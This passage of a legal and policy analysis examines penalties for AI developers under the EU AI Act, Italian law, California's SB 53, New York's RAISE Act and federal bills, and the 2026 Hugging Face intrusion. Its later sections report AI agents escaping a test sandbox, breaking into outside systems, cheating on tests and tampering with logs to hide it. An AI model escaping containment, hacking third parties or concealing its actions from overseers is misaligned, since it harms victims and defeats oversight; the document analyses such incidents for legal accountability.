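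That would take staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. National governments are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage"; 高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

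### Why the EU chose administrative fines

The EU has little power over criminal law. Its treaties allow it to require member states to create crimes in certain serious cross-border fields, such as terrorism, or where criminal penalties are essential to make an existing EU policy work. It must do this through a directive, which national parliaments then turn into their own offences. The AI Act could not have created crimes by itself, because it is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and it rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the single market.

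This explains the form of the Act better than it explains the absence of criminal penalties. The EU adopted a directive on criminal penalties for market abuse in 2014 and one on environmental crime in 2024. It could have tried the same for AI, but it would have been hard to argue that criminal penalties were essential to a policy that nobody had yet tried to enforce without them.

It also had a model to copy in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which since May 2018 has let regulators fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Tying the limit to turnover lets regulators impose fines that matter to large companies. When Britain fined Facebook in 2018 for letting the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvest users' data, an older law capped the fine at £500,000, a trivial amount for a company of that size.

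An administrative fine should also be quicker, because no court is involved unless the company appeals.

The last reason is the rule against punishing the same conduct twice, known as *ne bis in idem*. The rule can apply even to a penalty called administrative, because EU courts treat a fine as criminal if it is severe and meant to punish. Volkswagen benefited from the rule. Italy's competition authority fined it €5 million in 2016 for misleading buyers of its diesel cars, and Volkswagen appealed. While the appeal was pending, Germany imposed a €1 billion fine, which became final. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not normally uphold its fine if both fines concerned the same facts. A second penalty is allowed only where the law clearly provides for both sets of proceedings, the authorities coordinate them and the total is not excessive.

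If each member state could also prosecute AI companies, a minor conviction in one country might therefore block a large fine from the Commission. The Digital Omnibus addresses this risk only in general terms, with a preamble that calls on authorities to coordinate and to take account of fines that others have already imposed on the same provider for the same conduct. But the rule against double punishment protects only the person already punished, so convicting a manager would not stop the Commission from fining the company.

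### What fines under the GDPR have done

By the start of 2026, European regulators had imposed roughly €7 billion in GDPR fines. The five largest fines made up nearly half of that total.

| Company | Regulator and year | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland, 2023 | €1.2 billion | Sending Facebook users' data to the United States |
| Amazon | Luxembourg, 2021 | €746 million | Targeted advertising |
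| TikTok | Ireland, 2025 | €530 million | Sending users' data to China |
| Meta | Ireland, 2022 | €405 million | Children's data on Instagram |
| Meta | Ireland, 2023 | €390 million | Legal basis for personalised advertising |

Even the record fine was only about 1% of Meta's turnover, a quarter of the legal maximum. If the Commission also imposes a quarter of the maximum under the AI Act, the €50 billion company in the earlier example would pay about €375 million.

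Regulators have collected very little of the money. Ireland supervises most of the large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. By early 2026 its regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. An Irish court has to confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, and a company that appeals does not pay in the meantime. In Luxembourg, a court took until March 2025 to uphold Amazon's 2021 fine, and Amazon then appealed again.

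Delay makes a fine cheaper. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money and pays a €1 billion fine five years late without interest, the fine costs it about €680 million in today's terms. The chance that a court will cut or cancel the fine lowers the expected penalty further.

It is harder to tell whether the fines changed what companies do. Ireland fined Meta at least eight times between 2021 and 2024, but many of the later fines were for conduct that predated the earlier ones, so the repeated fines are weak evidence that deterrence failed. Orders to stop have sometimes had a much clearer effect. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The regulator fined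 OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT returned, and OpenAI appealed.

The Commission will probably collect fines under Article 101 more reliably than regulators have collected GDPR fines. It will impose them itself, as it does in competition cases, and a company that appeals against a Commission fine normally has to pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. Appeals can still take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and an EU court annulled the fine in 2022.

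### Italy's deepfake offence

The AI Act does not stop member states from adding criminal penalties, and Italy began to do so with Law 132 of September 2025 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Since 10 October 2025 it has been a crime in Italy to harm someone by spreading, without their consent, images, videos or voice recordings that were faked or altered with AI and could pass as real. The penalty is one to five years in prison, and prosecutors usually need a complaint from the victim. The law also lets courts increase the sentence for other crimes if the offender used AI in a way that made the crime more insidious or its consequences worse.

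These provisions apply to people who misuse AI, and a company that only supplies the tool is unlikely to be guilty. The EU's new ban covers more suppliers by forbidding companies to market a system intended to make sexual deepfakes without consent, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly makes them because it lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that breaks the ban risks the 7% fine, whereas Italy can imprison a person who spreads the images.

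### The crime of omitting safety measures

Law 132 also authorised the government to create a different kind of offence, aimed at those who make AI systems or use them professionally. It would cover failing to adopt or update safety measures when that failure creates a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The offence would not require anyone to be hurt, whereas South Korea's act applies only after a serious accident.

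The cabinet gave preliminary approval to two decrees under the law on 10 June 2026, according to Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA* (2026). The draft on criminal and civil liability, Camera dei deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), reached parliament two weeks later. The government then adopted it as Legislative Decree 160/2026, which has applied since 30 September. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the decree amends the criminal code and helps victims who sue, because a civil court will presume that a breach of the rules caused the harm.

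The draft placed the offence in a new Article 437-bis of the criminal code, next to an existing crime of omitting precautions against workplace accidents. The offence applied to anyone who failed to adopt the technical safety measures required for designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using a high-risk AI system. An engineer, a chief executive or a hospital manager could therefore be prosecuted, but a private user could not. The maximum sentence was ten years (Troccoli, 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici*).

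The mandate allowed the government to punish both intentional and negligent failures. Including negligence matters because Italian law requires intent for a crime of this seriousness unless the statute expressly covers negligence. Proving that an engineer deliberately left out a safeguard would be about as hard as proving what GM's managers knew. Parliament also told the government to specify how individuals and companies become liable, taking account of how much control the person had over the system.

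Italian criminal law exposes companies to smaller fines than the European Commission can impose. Italy holds a company responsible for listed offences that its managers or staff commit in its interest, unless it had an adequate compliance programme. The fine is usually no more than about €1.5 million, while the maximum for a model provider under Article 101 is at least ten times that. Italian courts can also suspend a company's activities, which would hurt it more than the fine.

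### Whether Italy's step is a good one

The Italian offence applies to managers, who usually escape the EU's fines, including managers of small companies that could never pay €15 million. It also punishes the dangerous omission itself, so prosecutors don't have to wait for an accident or show that anyone lied to a regulator, as US prosecutors did in the cases of Boeing, GM and Cruise. In this it resembles Polinsky and Shavell's penalty for using a substandard chemical tank.

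But the offence depends on other rules to specify the measures, and the EU's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a defendant can plausibly argue that no measure was required. Critics also say that the offence is badly worded, that Law 132 gave the government too little guidance in drafting it, and that companies which comply with the AI Act deserve more protection. The complaint about wording is serious because a person facing ten years in prison should be able to find out beforehand what the law requires. The appeals court in the Aricell case overturned charges over emergency exits for much the same reason.

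When the law allows many people to be charged, prosecutors may also pursue the wrong ones. The engineer who signed off a test is easier to convict than the executive who set the deadline, just as the safety operator was easier to convict than Uber. Fear of prosecution could make engineers less willing to record their doubts about a system, although a clear duty on a named senior manager would reduce that problem.

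For anyone worried about the most capable models, the offence's most serious weakness is that it probably doesn't cover them. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which the EU defines by use, such as recruitment or medical devices. A general-purpose model is covered only once someone builds it into such a system. Most companies that train the leading models are also in the United States and China. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and recent AI laws in California and New York have only civil penalties. Italian prosecutors would find it much easier to charge the Italian hospital or employer that uses an unsafe system than the foreign developer of the model inside it.

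## California and New York: AI laws with civil penalties only

California and New York have each passed a law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Violations of either law carry civil penalties, not criminal ones. In California, a developer that hides a serious incident from the authorities or misleads the public about its safety precautions risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill would have exposed developers to prosecution for perjury, but its sponsor removed that provision before the final votes.

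### How perjury left the California bill

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty weapon built with a model's help, and to be able to shut their models down. Developers also had to certify their compliance each year to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury. According to the bill's official summary, reproduced by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, this requirement expanded the scope of the crime of perjury.

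Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison, but a person commits it only by willfully stating as true something they know to be false. The bill would therefore have created an information offence, much like the ones prosecutors used against Boeing and Cruise. Openly releasing a dangerous model would not have been perjury, nor would honestly misjudging a model's risks.

The start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and critics warned that the clause could send developers to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He was right about the law, but a founder asked to swear that a poorly understood technology was safe might still worry about how a prosecutor would later read the certificate.

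Wiener gave way on 15 August 2024, amending the bill so that it "imposes no new criminal liability", according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would instead send the attorney general an unsworn statement of compliance, and would face only civil penalties for lying in it. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the revisions drew on industry feedback, notably from the AI developer Anthropic. According to the news report *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, Wiener also hoped to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google.

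Another amendment probably weakened the bill more. It limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so the state could no longer fine a developer just for skipping a precaution.

Despite these concessions, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after it had passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the voting record on LegiPlex. The bill no longer contained any criminal penalty by then. Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

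### What the two laws require

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, Senate Bill 53, exactly a year after the veto. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying had weakened this bill too. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its strictest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million.

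A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to that office. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

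An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to BillTrack50, another bill-tracking service. That prohibition was a true technology adoption rule, because a company could have broken it just by releasing an unsafe model. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the prohibition and copies most of California's duties. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes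 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
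| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general, in court; a new state office can fine developers that fail to register |
| Lawsuits by the public for a breach | No | No |

Employees can sue only over retaliation. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

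Under both laws, the $1 million penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but does not face that penalty if it fails to do so. New York also requires large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The office cannot refuse registration on the grounds that a model is unsafe, so registration does not work as a safety permit. The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day.

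The duty to follow a published framework gives companies worried about penalties a reason to promise less. Skipping a safety test breaks the law only if the company's framework promised the test. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### What a $1 million maximum can deter

Consider a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly the scale of the largest AI developers today. It earns $1 million in about ten minutes. If it has a 10% chance of paying the maximum for a violation, the expected penalty is

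0.1 × $1 million = $100,000,

or about one minute's revenue.

Suppose that skipping a promised test lets the company release a model a week early, which adds $20 million to its profits. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million ($20 million ÷ 0.1) to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. To reach that amount, the attorney general would need to prove 200 separate violations. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a breach that lasts for months might be one violation or many.

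The same company would have faced much larger penalties under the earlier drafts. The final version of SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. The table is based on an assumed training cost of $1 billion.

| Law or bill | Maximum for a first violation | Expected penalty at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
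| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE before the amendment | $10 million | $1 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million | $10 million |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | $150 million |

Only the European fine would outweigh the $20 million gain. Bringing back the crime of perjury would have given the person signing the certificate a reason to refuse to lie, though it would not have changed these figures for the company.

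The low maximum penalty is less of a problem for the simplest duties. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, so a company that hasn't would almost certainly be caught, and publishing one costs far less than $1 million. The same maximum applies to failing to report an incident inside the company, but the state may never learn of the incident, and reporting it could drive away customers or lead to an investigation.

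*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A defender of the law could cite this purpose to justify its light penalties. The purpose does support starting with light duties, but it is a poor reason for a light penalty on concealment, since a law meant to collect information depends on companies not hiding it.

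### Pressures that the calculation leaves out

The expected penalty includes only fines under these two laws. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that lies about safety could also face claims under consumer law or, if it is publicly listed, securities law. Its published framework can help a plaintiff or a regulator prove that it misled people, because the framework records what the company promised.

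State governments have been willing to use such laws. Florida has sued OpenAI for deceptive trade practices, negligence and selling a defective product, among other claims, and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The suit came weeks before OpenAI was expected to file for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. At that point, a lawsuit could hurt a company far more by shaking investors' confidence than any fine under SB 53 would. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

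The federal government can impose an even larger cost. The legal affairs site Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. The example company earns about $137 million a day, so an order that stopped even 1% of its sales would cost it more than $1 million a day.

These pressures may well matter more than SB 53's fines, but they do not reliably reward safety. Publicity hurts a company that reveals an incident more than one that keeps quiet. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and outsiders could not tell whether the other companies had had no such incidents or had not disclosed them.

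### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. New York's law is not yet in force.

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) called it a possible first test of the law and quoted OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance". The dispute was over how to read OpenAI's framework. Such disputes are predictable when companies write the rules they must follow, because they can write them ambiguously.

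That month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was expanding his office's expertise through an AI "oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). More staff should make the office more likely to detect violations, but it can't raise the maximum penalty.

Bonta's first major case against a developer over the safety of its model testing relied on older law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation,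 so the total can be large if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation. Nuisance law lets a court order a company to remove a danger, which could matter much more than a fine to a company of OpenAI's size.

The complaint also suggests how little SB 53 could add. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if the law had required a report each time and OpenAI had filed none, the maximum penalty for 80 unfiled reports would be $80 million, or about 14 hours of the example company's revenue.

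### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, first published by Lawfare, that the law "arguably" had not required this disclosure.

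California, New York and Illinois, which has a similar law, define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.

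A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nobody was killed or hurt at Hugging Face, and the known losses were far below $1 billion.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer. To qualify, the intrusion had to meet three conditions. First, the model must have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which could count. But Arnold and Llerena note that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

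Second, the deception must have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would deceive it and attack a real company.

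The last condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to meet, because the damage at Hugging Face was far less than mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. California could reply that the definition of catastrophic risk mentions autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the intrusion involved both. But the state would still have to show that harm on that scale had become materially more likely.

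Only California's law, SB 53, could have applied to OpenAI in July, because New York's had not taken effect. Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The report would also have been exempt from public records requests.

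Arnold and Llerena's best criticism is that the definition requires a company to settle questions that a report should help answer. Whether a model deceived its developer, or has become more dangerous, may only become clear after an investigation. They propose requiring reports of serious events such as loss of control or stolen models even when nobody is harmed, and giving agencies the power to investigate and to update the definition. New York already has some of this flexibility because the office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements. Arnold and Llerena do not propose heavier penalties, though a wider duty to report would also mean more events that a company might conceal.

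Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law but the work was not finished. In September, Wiener and the legislators Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading AI companies to agree on their own safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate companies that build AI models. New York City has an older law for organisations that use AI, Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business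 days before using it.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of it could cost about $550,000. That might be enough to make a medium-sized employer pay for an audit, if it expected the city to notice.

The city rarely noticed violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received only two. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring algorithms, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

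If all 17 violations were real, the city found about 6% of the violations in the companies it checked. An employer in that group whose violations carried $550,000 in fines would have had an expected penalty of about $32,000. For the thousands of employers the city never checked, the expected penalty was close to zero.

Enforcing the law through complaints was unlikely to work, because most rejected applicants never learn that software screened them. The law also leaves employers to judge whether their tools are covered. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that uses no such tool, or lets a human make the real decision, does not have to publish either.

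Frontier developers are easier to monitor in one respect, because there are so few of them, but inspectors can't find an unreported incident by checking a website. They can look for the documents required by Local Law 144 that way, and New York City still missed most of the apparent violations. California will probably depend on employees to reveal unreported incidents, which makes the whistleblower rules one of the more important parts of SB 53.

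### Three federal bills

Congress, by contrast, has considered criminal penalties for AI companies. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct or that it encourages suicide, self-harm or violence. Prosecutors could charge a company for putting the product into use, even if the company had not lied to a regulator. US vehicle-safety law does not allow such charges.

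However, the maximum criminal fine would be $100,000 per offence, a tenth of the civil maximum under SB 53. As introduced, the offences carry no prison term, so managers would have much less reason to fear a conviction. The fines could become significant if prosecutors charged many offences. Otherwise, the bill would affect a large company mainly through the stigma and side effects of a criminal record.

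The AI Kill Switch Act would use daily fines. Daily fines suit a continuing breach because each day of delay costs the company more, but their effect depends heavily on the amount. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register would be trivial for a frontier developer. The EU's maximum daily penalty for some AI systems would cost the $50 billion company about $7 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would set national rules for frontier developers. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. Its most immediate effect on penalties might be to remove some, because it would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the central parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The bill would leave states' general laws alone, so California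 could probably still bring nuisance and unfair competition cases like the one against OpenAI.

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Federal preemption of state laws

A Trump administration executive order of 11 December 2025 tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president's order can't repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

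Political pressure can still stop a bill from passing. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia still went on to defeat a sitting senator.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections has changed who will write the next draft. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws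 to remain after the elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. If that standard replaces the state laws, then at least for companies that can earn $1 million in ten minutes, the size of the maximum penalty will matter more than whether Congress calls it civil or criminal.

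## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. A person who did the same would almost certainly face criminal charges, but by early December OpenAI did not appear to have faced any. The main US hacking law requires intent, and there is no sign that anyone at the company intended the break-in.

### What the agents did

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their hacking skills. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish of the law firm Ballard Spahr, the agents reached the open internet on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's systems two days later. They took about 17,000 actions in less than two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July.

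Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, later testified to a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

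OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations because staff had mistakenly left some test environments connected to the internet. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta and Google later made similar disclosures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published an incident report on 4 August. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute all happened during evaluations, not in ordinary commercial use. A law that covered only released products would not have applied to them.

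*MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI's agents had already hijacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a site for sharing code, to pass test answers to each other. OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers found it.

### What the hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Its central offences apply to someone who gets into a "protected computer" without authorisation, which in practice covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Hugging Face's servers qualify, and the agents had no authorisation, since they used stolen credentials.

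It is harder to say who accessed the servers. Prosecutors could treat the agents as tools through which OpenAI entered the servers, as a hacker does by running a program. But a tool has no intent, so prosecutors would have to find the intent in a person at OpenAI. They could instead argue that the agents acted for themselves. The agents behaved purposefully enough, but the federal attribution rule holds a company responsible for the acts of its employees, and an AI agent is not an employee.

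The act contains several offences, with different rules on intent.

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional | None required |
| Computer fraud | Knowing, with intent to defraud | Intent to defraud |
| Sending damaging code | Must knowingly send the code | Intentional |
| Reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless |
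| Damage and loss | Intentional | None required |

The recklessness clause, which seems the best fit for a careless test, covers only a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, is enough for the damage but not for the access. The clause therefore covers a hacker who breaks in to look around and recklessly crashes the server, but not a company that carelessly lets its software break in, unless someone there meant the software to do so.

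Justice Department guidance makes prosecution even harder. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. For most of July's intrusion, OpenAI's staff may not have known that any access was taking place.

### The case for charging OpenAI, and the doubts

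Cohen and colleagues think a company in OpenAI's position could still be liable. They argue that it may be reckless to task a highly capable model with exploiting software flaws while deliberately reducing its safeguards and leaving it any link to outside networks.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, disagrees. He told CyberScoop that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company.

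Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of them. Morris had not meant to cause damage, and the program spread much faster than he expected. A federal appeals court still upheld his conviction, because the law at the time required proof that he intended to access the computers, but not that he intended to damage them.

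*Morris* would defeat the argument that OpenAI meant no harm, but not its better argument that it did not intend the access. Morris designed his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in a closed environment. The lawyers' other precedent, a 2021 civil case about a Porsche software update that damaged customers' cars, is weak for the same reason, because Porsche chose to send the update.

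A court has already applied the act to an AI agent in a civil case. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. The judge found Amazon likely to succeed on some claims. Nobody at Perplexity directed each purchase, but the company had built the browser to enter such accounts and allegedly continued after Amazon told it to stop. The appeals court has suspended the judge's order against Perplexity while it considers the case.

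President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". Cohen and colleagues treat the order as increasing the risk for developers. That is doubtful, because a president can't widen a criminal statute and the order's wording fits people who use AI to commit crimes. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". On that view, the FBI would not pursue OpenAI.

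Bailey has the better argument. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him saying that a company would have to be "at least reckless". Calo describes recklessness as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would occur, which is closer to the usual legal definition of knowledge than of recklessness.

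Even a conviction might not cost OpenAI much directly. The maximum federal fine for a company is generally $500,000 per felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is higher. The developer in the earlier examples, with annual revenue of $50 billion, takes in $500,000 about every five minutes, so the criminal record would matter more than the fine.

### Whether repeated incidents prove knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim it did not know this was possible. After the second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, the next one is at least "knowing".

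Anthropic announced its intrusions after OpenAI announced its own, but it found them by searching old records, so the order of the announcements doesn't show what Anthropic knew when it ran the tests. For OpenAI, much depends on whether any of its staff knew about the May incidents before July. A breach after July would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI could hardly say that it had no warning. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, dates a breach of an Australian government health website by OpenAI's agents to around September.

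However, a warning that agents might hack someone falls short of knowledge that they will. Criminal law usually treats people as knowing a result only if they are practically certain of it. Suppose a company runs 100 hacking tests, each with a 2% chance of ending in an intrusion. The chance of at least one intrusion is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

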